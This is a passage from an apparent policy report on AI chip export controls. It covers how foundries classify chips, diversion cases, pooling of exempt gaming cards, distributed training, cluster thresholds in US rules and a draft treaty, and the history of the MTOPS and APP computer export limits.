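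Phones can also adapt a finished model to their owner. Zheng and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Their system adapted a model with 4 billion weights using 1.48 million tokens in about eight to nine hours, at 46 to 53 tokens per second. When three other models were tested on tagging films, the versions trained on a phone scored within about one percentage point of those trained on a gaming graphics card.

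Phone NPUs give software access only to the calculations needed to run a model, so Zheng and colleagues had to add the backward calculations for training. They kept the most sensitive weights in 16 bits and the rest in 8, because storing all of them in 8 bits roughly doubled the error in the training corrections. They also used an external cooler for the full runs. In a shorter test without one, the phone paused 81 times to cool down and averaged 27 tokens per second.

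The NPU did most of the multiplication, but at 50 tokens per second it performed only about 1.2 trillion operations per second, or 7 percent of the fastest rate that Zheng and colleagues measured. Much of the remaining time went to work on the CPU, so a higher TPP would have helped little here as well.

A single phone can't practically train a language model from scratch. At 50 tokens per second, processing 15 trillion tokens would take about 9,500 years. A common training method also needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 128 GB for a model with 8 billion weights. Phones can't easily share the work because they lack fast data-centre links such as NVLink, which *Dynamic Flow, Static Graph* (2026) contrasts with phones' limited memory systems. Over Wi-Fi at 0.1 GB per second, sending one 16 GB set of corrections would take almost three minutes.

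Robot computers have fewer of these limits. Jetson Thor has 128 GB of memory and four network ports, intended mainly for cameras and other sensors, that can together send 12.5 GB per second. Eight Thors could combine the corrections for the 8-billion-weight model in about 2.2 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds on H100s. Each Thor would still spend most of its time on arithmetic if it processed enough text between exchanges.

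## Applying the criteria at the chip factory

Export controls can be applied using a finished chip's datasheet, but a production cap requires classifying the chip before or during manufacture, when its designer may not have settled its speed, memory or market. US rules already require foundries to recognise AI chips this early, based on the number of transistors and the presence of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Foundries can check both more easily than arithmetic speed.

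### What the factories can see

The designer sends the foundry a layout file containing the shapes to print on each layer of the chip. The foundry prints many copies of the die on each silicon wafer. A packaging firm, which may be the foundry itself, cuts up the wafer, mounts one or more dies in each package and attaches any HBM. Tests before and after packaging find faulty circuits and measure how fast each chip can run.

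| Information | Foundry | Packaging firm |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | Yes | From the foundry's paperwork |
| Die area | Yes | Yes |
| Transistor count | Estimate from the area or layout | Only with the foundry's figures |
| Dies in the finished package | Only if it does the packaging | Yes |
| HBM | Sometimes, from the memory connections in the layout | Yes |
| Final clock speed and disabled circuits | Only if it does the final testing | Only if it does the final testing |
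| Later firmware and final buyer | No | No |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notes that contracts can forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's layout file, and that a chip's performance is hard to judge from the file. An engineer might be able to count the matrix units, but total processing performance (TPP) also depends on the clock speed.

Nvidia's RTX 5060 Ti gaming card, for example, has a TPP of about 1,520 at its rated 2.57 GHz. The foundry would make the same die if Nvidia sold the chip for data centres at a speed 6 percent higher. That version's TPP would exceed 1,600 and its performance density would be about 8.9, so it would need a full licence for China.

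### The 2023 warning sign and Huawei's dies

In October 2023 BIS told foundries to treat an order for a chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign. A foundry that received such an order had to investigate and, if doubts remained, ask BIS for advice or apply for a licence.

The sign required both features, so it missed accelerators without HBM. CSET pointed out that it would also miss most server processors and recommended a separate sign for them. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could reach the 3A090 thresholds. A customer could also order dies with just under that many transistors and have another company combine them in one package.

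A large diversion came to light in October 2024. Clarke reports in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* that TSMC suspended shipments to Xiamen Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a die matching Sophgo's order turned up in Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator. Huawei was on the US list of restricted organisations, but Sophgo was not. Sophgo denied having done business with Huawei.

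US officials told the think tank CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that researchers still found TSMC dies in Huawei's next accelerator, the Ascend 910C, a year after the suspension. Each 910C uses two dies, so 2 million would be enough for up to a million accelerators. A regulator who counts only packaged chips would miss a stockpile of dies like this until someone packaged them.

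### The January 2025 presumption

Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* traces the next foundry rule to the Sophgo case. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the rule on 16 January 2025 and required compliance from 31 January. Foundries and packaging firms must presume that a logic chip falls under 3A090.a, and is for data centres, if its process is 16/14 nanometres or smaller or uses non-planar transistors. They can overcome the presumption in three ways:

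- An approved or authorised designer supplies a datasheet or other statement showing that the chip's TPP and performance density are outside 3A090.a.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, and confirms that the whole package is below the transistor limit.
- A packaging firm on BIS's approved list confirms the same.

The limit is 30 billion transistors, but for chips without HBM it rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The Bureau of Industry and Security's text has no higher limit for 2028, which looks like a drafting error.

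BIS initially approved 24 packaging firms and 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek, Sony and Tesla. Until 13 April 2026, other designers could count as authorised if they were headquartered in Taiwan or certain partner countries, had no Chinese parent and let the foundry report on them to BIS every quarter. Since then, these designers have also had to apply for approval, and their authorised status ends 180 days after they apply.

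The transistor limit never applies to most well-known consumer chips, because BIS trusts their designers to classify them. That approach would be riskier under a production cap, because Nvidia and AMD would be classifying their own products, and they are the designers who would gain most from having an accelerator counted as a civilian chip.

Industry's objections were mostly about timing and small orders. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) points out that the foundry needs the packaging firm's confirmation before shipping the wafers. No finished chip exists at that stage, so the packaging firm can confirm only what it plans to build. A production cap that relied on such statements would need a second check after packaging.

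The association also asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, and prototypes from wafers that several customers share. As a fallback, it suggested dropping the approved-packager requirement for up to 600 loose dies or 10 wafers per customer on each shared production run. A limit on quantity alone would be too loose for large dies, because 600 H100 dies would have a total TPP of 9.5 million, about four-fifths of the November 2026 threshold for a whole data centre.

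It's unclear how strictly anyone enforced the rule at first. Tom's Hardware reported that the government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but Morrison Foerster says the announcement was about the AI Diffusion Rule. The presumption that a chip is controlled relied on the worldwide licence requirement created by the Diffusion Rule, and it has little effect if the chip's destination requires no licence. In August 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, complained that it was unclear whether TSMC could ship unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without these checks.

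### Estimating the number of transistors

The rule offers a quick estimate that requires no access to the layout:

Approximate transistor count = transistors the process can fit per mm² × die area in mm²

Using outside estimates of how densely TSMC's processes can pack transistors, a die reaches 30 billion at these sizes:

| Process generation | Transistors per mm², millions | Area that reaches 30 billion |
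|---|---|---|
| 16 nanometres | About 29 | 1,030 mm² |
| 7 nanometres | About 91 | 330 mm² |
| 5 nanometres | About 138 | 217 mm² |
| 3 nanometres | About 215 | 140 mm² |

A single 16-nanometre die always passes, because even the largest possible die, at about 858 mm², has too few transistors to reach the limit. On newer processes, the quick estimate can reach the limit for chips small enough for a laptop. The estimate is usually too high, since no designer fills a whole die at the maximum density. For the H100, it gives about 112 billion transistors, but the chip has 80 billion. In close cases, the foundry or packaging firm can use the layout file for a better estimate.

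A transistor count taken from the layout can still be disputed, because designers add dummy transistors, which do no work but help the factory etch and polish the wafer evenly. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to exclude them from the count so that they wouldn't make a civilian chip fail the criteria. The foundry would then have to check that transistors labelled as dummies really did nothing.

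### Testing the checks on real chips

The table applies the checks to several chips, ignoring whether BIS has approved the designer:

| Chip | Transistors, billions | HBM | 2023 warning sign | Below 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A17 Pro, phone | 19 | No | No | Yes |
| MediaTek Dimensity 9400, phone | 29.1 | No | No | Yes |
| Apple M3 Max, laptop | 92 | No | No | No |
| Nvidia RTX 5060 Ti, gaming | 21.9 | No | No | Yes |
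| Nvidia RTX 5070, gaming | 31.1 | No | No | No |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, gaming, and L40S, data centre | 76.3 | No | No | No |
| Nvidia V100, accelerator from 2017 | 21.1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia A100, accelerator | 54.2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia H100 and H20, accelerators | 80 | Yes | Yes | No |

Apple's laptop chip has 15 percent more transistors than the H100, but its TPP is well below 1,600. Much of the chip consists of processor cores, on-chip memory and video circuits. A transistor limit high enough to exempt it would exempt the H100 too.

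HBM distinguishes these civilian chips from the accelerators better, except for the L40S. But a foundry that makes only the bare die has to infer the HBM from the layout, where each stack needs over a thousand closely spaced data connections. That doesn't work if the connections are on another die. AMD's MI325X has them on its base dies, so a foundry that saw only the compute dies would find no sign of HBM. The packaging firm could check more easily.

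The 30-billion-transistor limit can also miss a controlled chip. Suppose a designer made a die with about 40 percent of an A100's circuits, on 325 mm² of the same 7-nanometre process. It would have a TPP of about 1,960 and the A100's performance density of 6.04, so a data-centre version would be controlled under 3A090.a. But it would have only about 21 billion transistors, and even the quick estimate would be slightly below 30 billion. The transistor count would therefore give the foundry no reason to stop the order.

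### The routes closed in November 2026

On 19 November 2026 BIS closed the two routes based on transistor counts to some designers. According to a Korean newspaper report, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이형두, 2026), the change applies if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The report describes the target as Chinese-backed shell companies in Southeast Asia that split AI chips into dies below the transistor limit. These designers can now overcome the presumption only with approved or authorised status, which companies with a Chinese parent can't get.

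TSMC responded by halting affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains a US licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report. Before the change, some Chinese AI chip designers were still using its 7-nanometre process. Chinese designers can generally still use TSMC's 28- and 40-nanometre processes if their chips have no HBM and need no advanced packaging. TSMC also checks customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes, including when orders are placed through subsidiaries abroad.

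The new rule makes evasion harder but also affects ordinary chips. Xiaomi's XRING O1 phone chip, which TSMC makes on a 3-nanometre process, has 19 billion transistors. Under the January 2025 rule, TSMC or an approved packaging firm could have cleared such a chip by confirming its transistor count. Now the chip needs a licence unless an exception applies, even if it does AI arithmetic slowly.

A worldwide production cap would have to apply the same technical test to Xiaomi and Apple, so it couldn't make up for a weak test by treating designers differently by country.

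### One die, several products

Even a perfect reading of the layout doesn't settle how to classify a die that goes into several products. Nvidia's largest gaming die of 2022 has 144 processor blocks. After testing, Nvidia disables some of them, partly because of manufacturing defects and partly to create products at different prices:

| Product | Working blocks | TPP | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| L40S | 142 | About 5,800 | Data centres |
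| L40 | 142 | About 2,900 | Data centres |
| RTX 4090 | 128 | About 5,285 | Gaming |
| RTX 4090D | 114 | About 4,707 | Gaming in China |
| RTX 5880 Ada | 110 | About 4,430 | Workstations |

The L40S has twice the TPP of the L40, although both have the same number of working blocks. Nvidia slowed the L40's matrix arithmetic, a change no one could detect from the die's size or layout. After the foundry has made the dies, the company can also decide how many to use for each product. Nvidia could put the dies in L40S cards if a regulator exempted the design as a gaming chip, but every RTX 4090 would count towards the cap if the regulator restricted it.

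### Counting silicon as made or as configured

A cut-down chip takes up as much of a wafer as the full version. A wafer holds about 63 dies of the H100's size, by the same geometric estimate as before. Their total TPP would be about 1 million if they were sold as H100s and about 150,000 if they were sold as H20s.

Counting chips as configured would rate H20s by the computing performance their buyers get. It would also avoid penalising makers for defects. If a process leaves an average of one defect per 10 cm² of silicon, only about 44 percent of dies as large as the H100's have no defects. Makers salvage many of the rest by disabling the faulty parts.

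But a count of configured chips is safe only if nobody can switch the disabled circuits back on. In 2010 and 2011, owners of AMD's Radeon HD 6950 graphics card restored disabled processors by installing the firmware of a more expensive model. Makers can prevent this by permanently changing fuses on the chip during testing. An inspector would still have to confirm that the fuses can't be bypassed. The maker could also stockpile unconfigured dies in the meantime.

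Counting silicon as made means counting each die against the designer's allowance at the full speed its design allows, as soon as the wafer leaves the foundry. Inspectors can count wafers and compare the dies with the registered layout, and later firmware changes don't affect the count. But they would need to agree on what full speed means. Even the H100 uses only 132 of its 144 blocks, so counting all 144 would raise its TPP from 15,832 to about 17,300, a speed no buyer gets. Using the fastest version on sale would be fairer, but a designer could use up less of its allowance by selling a slow version first and releasing the fast one later.

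This method would cause problems for gaming cards that share a die with accelerators. Nvidia could design a separate gaming die with slower matrix units, but it could then no longer sell imperfect data-centre dies to gamers. New masks and engineering might cost tens of millions of dollars. Spread over a million cards, $50 million would add $50 to the cost of each. That is affordable for a top gaming card, but the cost per unit would be too high for a product with small sales.

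Counting dies as made seems the better starting point for a production cap, because it covers unpackaged stock and doesn't depend on knowing the buyer. The regulator could return part of the allowance after packaging if inspectors confirmed that the maker had permanently disabled circuits. Basing the amount returned on TPP alone would give back too much for a chip like the H20. The maker would recover 85 percent of the allowance, even though the chip can generate text faster than an H100 for a single user.

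## Pooling exempt chips and limits on clusters

The US rules limit how fast an exempt chip can be, but not how many a buyer can own. A company that can't get 1,000 H100s could buy several thousand gaming cards instead and train a model on them together.

### Matching 1,000 H100s with gaming cards

A thousand H100s have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 15.8 million. Matching that on paper would take about 3,300 cards just under the 4,800 limit, or about 3,360 of Nvidia's RTX 4090D, which has a TPP of 4,707.

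Training requires more cards because developers usually keep the running totals in 32 bits, which halves the RTX 4090D's speed but not the H100's. The buyer then needs about 6,700 cards to match 1,000 H100s. In the earlier example of a model with 70 billion weights split across eight chips, H100s take 0.43 seconds for a step's arithmetic and 0.17 seconds for the exchanges. Eight RTX 4090Ds would take about 2.9 seconds for the arithmetic and 2.35 seconds for the exchanges. If the arithmetic and exchanges do not overlap at all, the slower links raise the number of cards needed to about 8,700.

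| Hardware | Price | Power | Time between interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | $30 million | 0.7 MW | 51 hours |
| 3,360 RTX 4090Ds, equal TPP | $6 million | 1.4 MW | 15 hours |
| 6,700 RTX 4090Ds, equal speed with 32-bit totals | $12 million | 2.9 MW | 8 hours |
| 8,700 RTX 4090Ds, equal speed including exchanges | $16 million | 3.7 MW | 6 hours |

The prices are based on $30,000 per H100 and the RTX 4090D's launch price, and exclude servers and networks. The estimate of interruptions assumes that each card fails as often as one of Meta's H100s did, though gaming cards may fail more often. At these prices, 8,700 cards cost about half as much as the H100s. The extra 3 MW would add about $2.1 million a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, which a buyer with no legal way to get H100s might well accept.

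Together, the 3,360 cards have slightly more memory than 1,000 H100s, but each card has only 24 GB. Training the example model with 8 billion weights takes about 128 GB, which fits on two H100s but needs six cards. Splitting a model across more cards requires more exchanges between them. Using cards that workshops have rebuilt with 48 GB would reduce the number needed to three.

### The IAPS stockpiling study

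IAPS simulated how many gaming cards Chinese buyers could collect by 2035. Its study appears to date from 2024, since it supports a US budget request for fiscal 2025 and treats GPT-5 as a future model. It has three scenarios:

| Scenario | How the buyer gets cards | IAPS's view |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Legal imports, kept low enough not to provoke stricter controls | Likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking mostly work and policy on gaming cards doesn't change much |
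| Massive investment | Very large legal imports with broad access to the market | Implausible, because the US would respond; an upper bound |
| Improved enforcement | Fewer legal imports, plus smuggling | What better policy could achieve |

IAPS concludes that a well-funded buyer could assemble hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number to about a third. IAPS expects such a stockpile to be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with as much computation as IAPS anticipated for GPT-5.

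The claim about GPT-4 looks reasonable. Outsiders estimate that training the model took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. 100,000 RTX 4090Ds running at 20 percent of their peak speed with 32-bit accumulation could do this in about 11 weeks.

A stockpiler would now be further behind leading developers than when IAPS wrote. Developers then typically trained the most advanced models on tens of thousands of data-centre chips. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that by November 2026 these limits were pushing clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators beyond single data centres. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s would have the same total TPP as 750,000 cards at the 4,800 limit, so a stockpile that took most of a decade to build might only match the nominal performance of one of today's large clusters. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so a buyer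 who reached that level in 2029 would be about four years behind.

IAPS expected the gap to widen anyway. It estimated that data-centre chips would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035. The 2025 figure is close to the ratio of TPPs and well below the 8.7 in the example above, so IAPS probably assumed that good engineering can hide most of the communication time.

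Whether anyone builds such a stockpile depends largely on the alternatives. IAPS forecast that the stockpile would provide at most a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips. Buyers could also smuggle accelerators or rent them abroad instead of using gaming cards. The November 2026 rule on remote access makes renting harder, which could make gaming cards more attractive.

IAPS wants BIS to monitor where gaming cards go, to require careful customer checks from exporters, and to deny licence exceptions to companies on its restricted list and their close partners. It also wants BIS to deny exceptions for any future card that is highly suitable for large AI workloads. This last proposal would affect the RTX 5090, which needs an exception for China, but not the exempt RTX 5090D.

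### Training over the internet

A company with its own building can connect gaming cards through a fast local network. Volunteers and small firms have tried training models on computers connected only by the internet, which is harder. If each computer had to send its corrections after every step, one exchange could take tens of minutes on a home connection, whereas a whole step in a data centre takes less than a second.

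*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest well-documented training run on mostly consumer cards. The run took 40 days and trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens. The organisers ran a few of the machines themselves, and 330 contributors supplied the rest. Computers joined 669 times and left 607 times, or about one change every 45 minutes.

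The organisers divided the model's layers into seven stages, so that no contributor had to hold all of it. At 16 bytes per weight, each stage needs about 20 GB during training, which just fits on a 24 GB card. They also made two changes to reduce communication:

- Software compresses the data passing between stages to about a hundredth of its size.
- Computers with the same stage average only a small part of their weights, infrequently and in the background, so nobody has to wait.

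If a computer disappears, the software sends its work to another one with the same stage.

Avraham and colleagues report that their pool reached 63 percent of the efficiency of a group of H100s in a data centre, with a training error close to that of a conventional run. That is impressive for home connections, but the pool was small. Based on their figures, it had the theoretical speed of about 41 H100s and did the work of about 26.

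Earlier projects were of similar size or smaller. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) mentions a public run with 7.5 billion weights. It also mentions volunteers who used consumer hardware to finish a job in 22 days that would have taken eight V100 accelerators more than three months. Their combined hardware matched roughly 35 V100s, which date from 2017.

Developers have trained much larger models by linking data-centre accelerators over the internet. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens, but expected each participant to have at least eight B200s. The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6 percent of Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre in 2023 on almost twice as many tokens. Despite having 40 billion weights, an earlier internet-trained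 model, Psyche Consilience, scored 24.2 percent in the same comparison, about what guessing would give.

In this run, each participant trained alone for 30 steps and then sent only 64 of every 4,096 changes to the weights. Each change took 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position, so each exchange took about 2 GB instead of the 288 GB needed for all the changes at 32 bits. If the method works for a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, the same compression would weaken the proposal for sets of chips with slow outside links, because the model's corrections would take 18 seconds to leave a set instead of 22 minutes.

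Developers can't simply use this method with gaming cards, because each participant has to hold the whole model. At 16 bytes per weight, that takes about 1,150 GB of memory, or 48 cards with 24 GB each. Although Covenant-72B is good evidence that large-scale training can tolerate slow links, it therefore only weakly supports the idea that exempt chips can replace accelerators.

The table estimates the computation in each run at six operations per weight per token:

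| Run | Hardware | Weights, billions | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | Mostly consumer cards, over the internet | 8.6 | 2.6 × 10²² |
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | Up to 112 H100s, over the internet | 10 | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | Servers with at least eight B200s, over the internet | 72 | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Largest Llama 3 model, 2024 | Up to 16,384 H100s, in a data centre | 405 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
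| Hypothetical run of 90 days at 40 percent of full speed | 100,000 H100s | | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

Llama 3 took about 1,500 times as much computation as Pluralis-8B. Doing that much in 40 days with the same kind of pool would take almost 500,000 contributors. The hypothetical run is eight times as large as Llama 3's, and a cluster of newer chips would do more still. However, *Unextractable Protocol Models* points out that larger models have an advantage here, because splitting them into stages takes less communication relative to the arithmetic.

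Pooled cards are better suited to generating text than to training a large model from scratch. In reinforcement learning, small groups of cards could each generate attempts at a task and only occasionally download new weights. If the model fits on a few cards, slow links between groups would have little effect on performance. As this kind of training becomes more important, pools of exempt cards could become more useful even if the cards get no faster.

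### The US threshold for data centres

A regulator can also limit the total capacity of connected chips, regardless of each chip's speed. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did this in November 2026 for data centres that serve companies from China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around the chip controls by using data centres in third countries. Data centres that already serve these companies above the capacity threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

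The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, or about 758 H100s, still allows a lot of training. At 40 percent of full speed, 758 H100s could do the arithmetic for DeepSeek-V3's training in about four months. The rescinded AI Diffusion Rule also limited total TPP. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, one of its licence exceptions stopped at 26.9 million TPP, which the White House equated with roughly 1,700 advanced chips.

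BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing one cluster between two buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The threshold applies to the computing power that restricted companies can use, so a data centre of any size can serve them without a licence if their share stays below the threshold.

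Suppose a Chinese company rented 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. Every contract would be below the threshold, but the company would have 7,500 H100s. Training one model on all of them might make the sites count as linked, but the operators might not know about each other. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged files through ordinary cloud storage rather than connecting directly. An operator would see a customer uploading a few gigabytes at a time, which is unlikely to raise suspicion. The customer checks that BIS requires would show who owns the company but not where else it rents.

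Exempt gaming cards probably don't count towards the threshold. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers chips in 3A090, except separately sold high-bandwidth memory, as well as computers and related products containing those chips. A data centre with 1,790 RTX 5090s would reach the threshold, because that card's TPP of 6,704 puts it in 3A090. A data centre with 100,000 RTX 5090Ds would apparently need no licence under this rule, although its total TPP would be 475 million.

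The rules are less clear for data centres that mix exempt and non-exempt chips. If a Chinese customer rents 500 H100s and 1,000 RTX 4090Ds, the total is 12.6 million TPP with the gaming cards and 7.9 million without them. BIS could close this gap by counting every chip in a data centre that the customer can use for AI, including exempt ones. People could still buy the cards without restriction, and only operators of large clusters would have to count them.

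### A limit of 16 H100s in a draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much lower limit. Its draft treaty would require owners to keep any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, so the limit is about 253,000 TPP, or about 2% of the US threshold. The treaty would also cover any cluster whose accelerators had more than 1,280 GB of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s.

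The draft counts any chips that an owner could set up for AI, so exempting a card from export controls wouldn't exempt a large cluster of them. An owner would reach both the computing and memory limits with 54 RTX 4090Ds. Only 27 cards rebuilt to hold 48 GB would exceed the memory limit, although rebuilding a card doesn't change its TPP.

Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on a task together. That is faster than ordinary home internet connections, so neighbours with gaming PCs wouldn't form a cluster by accident. But the contributors to Pluralis-8B would have formed one, because they trained one model together and their pool had the theoretical speed of about 41 H100s.

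Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 H100s to fit their limits on training. The draft requires approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²² operations and bans those above 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s using 8-bit numbers at half of full speed would take about a week to reach the first limit and two years to reach the second. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, far more than hobbyists normally spend, so few private owners would have to declare anything.

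The time limit fails if someone combines many small clusters. A hundred hidden sites with 15 H100s each could reach 10²⁴ operations in about a week at the same efficiency, if slow links between sites didn't delay the work. The draft prohibits combining clusters this way, but inspectors would have to find the sites to enforce the ban.

### Finding large pools and small ones

Large pools of gaming cards should be easier to find than H100 clusters of the same capacity. Matching the TPP of 10,000 H100s would take about 33,600 RTX 4090Ds. These would draw about 14 MW before cooling, twice as much as the H100s, and the operator would have to buy, install and repair more than three times as many devices. Scher and colleagues consider data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents easy to find and those with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000 and think clusters below 100 could be quite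 difficult to find.

A pool spread across homes lacks most of these signs. One RTX 4090D draws about as much power as a small heater, and its internet traffic could pass for video calls or backups. Pluralis-8B was easy to notice because its organisers published a live dashboard and invited strangers to join. A secret project couldn't recruit that way. A government could place cards in its own offices and universities, but thousands of people might then know something about the project, and any of them could report it.

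*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres, because distributed training could let many sites of, say, 5,000 chips act as one. Tracking works for accelerators, which are expensive and come from a few companies. But tracking gaming cards would undo much of their exemption, which was meant to let people buy and resell them without reporting to anyone.

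Finding small pools would intrude on people's privacy, because inspectors might need household electricity records, internet traffic or software that reports what a graphics card is doing. Most of the people they investigated would be legally playing games, editing films or running small models. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring consumer computers is possible and call it "certainly not morally desirable".

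The pressure to do this could grow, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls by two-thirds each year. To offset this, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop to about 0.6 in three years, which two RTX 4090Ds would exceed. This is one reason their draft also restricts research into better training methods, though doing so has serious drawbacks.

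Checking bulk sales would be less intrusive. Under the draft, governments would make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. A gamer who buys one RTX 4090D (0.3 H100-equivalents) would be below that threshold, while an order for four would be above it. A higher cutoff, such as 20 cards, would spare almost all households and small studios from monitoring. It would miss a buyer who sent a hundred people to different shops, but collecting 8,700 cards that way would be slow and hard to keep secret.

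## How fixed thresholds age and are revised

The US government has tried before to separate ordinary computers from powerful ones with a single number. In 1991 the Commerce Department began rating computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and requiring export licences for those above a set rating. By the end of the decade, a home computer had exceeded one of the limits.

### Personal computers and the MTOPS limits

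Like total processing performance (TPP), an MTOPS rating was a theoretical maximum. It gave 64-bit operations full weight and 32-bit operations two-thirds weight. If a machine's processors did not share memory, the first counted in full, the next 31 at no more than 75 percent each, and any beyond the 256th at no more than 30 percent. Slow links between processors reduced these shares further, whereas TPP does not account for link speed.

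McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace the limits over ten years. From 1996 the table gives the licence limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China, Russia and India:

| Date | Licence limit, MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
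| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Personal computers reached a lower limit of 2,000 MTOPS. Above it, exporters needed a licence to sell to military buyers in these countries. To sell to civilian buyers, they had to notify the Commerce Department and wait ten days for objections, much as exporters of fast gaming cards now wait 25 days. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's audit agency, puts Motorola's G4 processor at 2,469 MTOPS and AMD's Athlon at 2,130.

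Apple used the G4 in its new Power Mac. President Clinton had announced in July 1999 that the 2,000 limit would rise to 6,500, but Congress required a six-month wait before such a change. MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* (2000) quotes an Associated Press report that Apple could not market the computer in more than 50 countries until January. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* describes a television advertisement in which Apple used the delay to boast that the government had classified a personal computer as a weapon.

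Japan had similar trouble with the PlayStation 2. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony's High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*, Sony needed a permit to export the console because of its possible military uses, although it had already sold 1.4 million in Japan. Hong, writing for a game industry site, reported that Sony would have needed a licence for any shipment of more than one console. The trade ministry reclassified the PlayStation 2 as a general-purpose product instead of raising a numerical threshold, and then relaxed the procedure.

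US officials repeatedly raised the performance limit for computer exports. In August 2000 they set it at 28,000 MTOPS because they expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, and thought nobody could control such common machines. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) objected that wide availability showed little about the danger. A government-sponsored study had found 172 military applications that ran on computers up to 28,000 MTOPS, and the president's justification covered 22 of them. Buyers could also link uncontrolled computers into clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS.

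By 2002 the limit was far above the performance of any home computer. McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktop computers in 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, when the limit was 190,000. In a later note on its report *Export Controls* (2002), GAO concluded that the government had changed the limits several times "without adequate justification".

### Adjusted peak performance

In April 2006 the US replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance (APP) in its computer controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls, had agreed to the change four months earlier. Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) gives the formula:

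APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is a processor's peak speed in trillions of floating-point operations per second, counting only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for any other processor. The weights roughly match the fraction of peak speed that each kind of supercomputer reached on real programs. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), and the new limit was 0.75 WT.

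Suppose two computers each perform 1 trillion 64-bit operations per second. The one with vector processors has an APP of 0.9 WT and needs a licence, while the one with non-vector processors has an APP of 0.3 WT and doesn't.

BIS left shorter numbers out of APP because cheap PC processors had gained circuits for processing them in sound and video, which inflated their MTOPS ratings by up to a factor of two. AI now depends on those shorter formats. Nvidia's B300 accelerator performs 1.2 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so rated as an ordinary processor it has an APP of 0.36 WT, about half the 2006 limit. Changing the limit would not have fixed this, because the important work had moved to arithmetic that APP doesn't count.

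The formula also excludes processors connected by a local network, so APP did not cover the clusters that had worried GAO. By then the control affected very few sales. BIS expected licence applications for these computers to fall by about 90 percent, or six applications, over the next six months.

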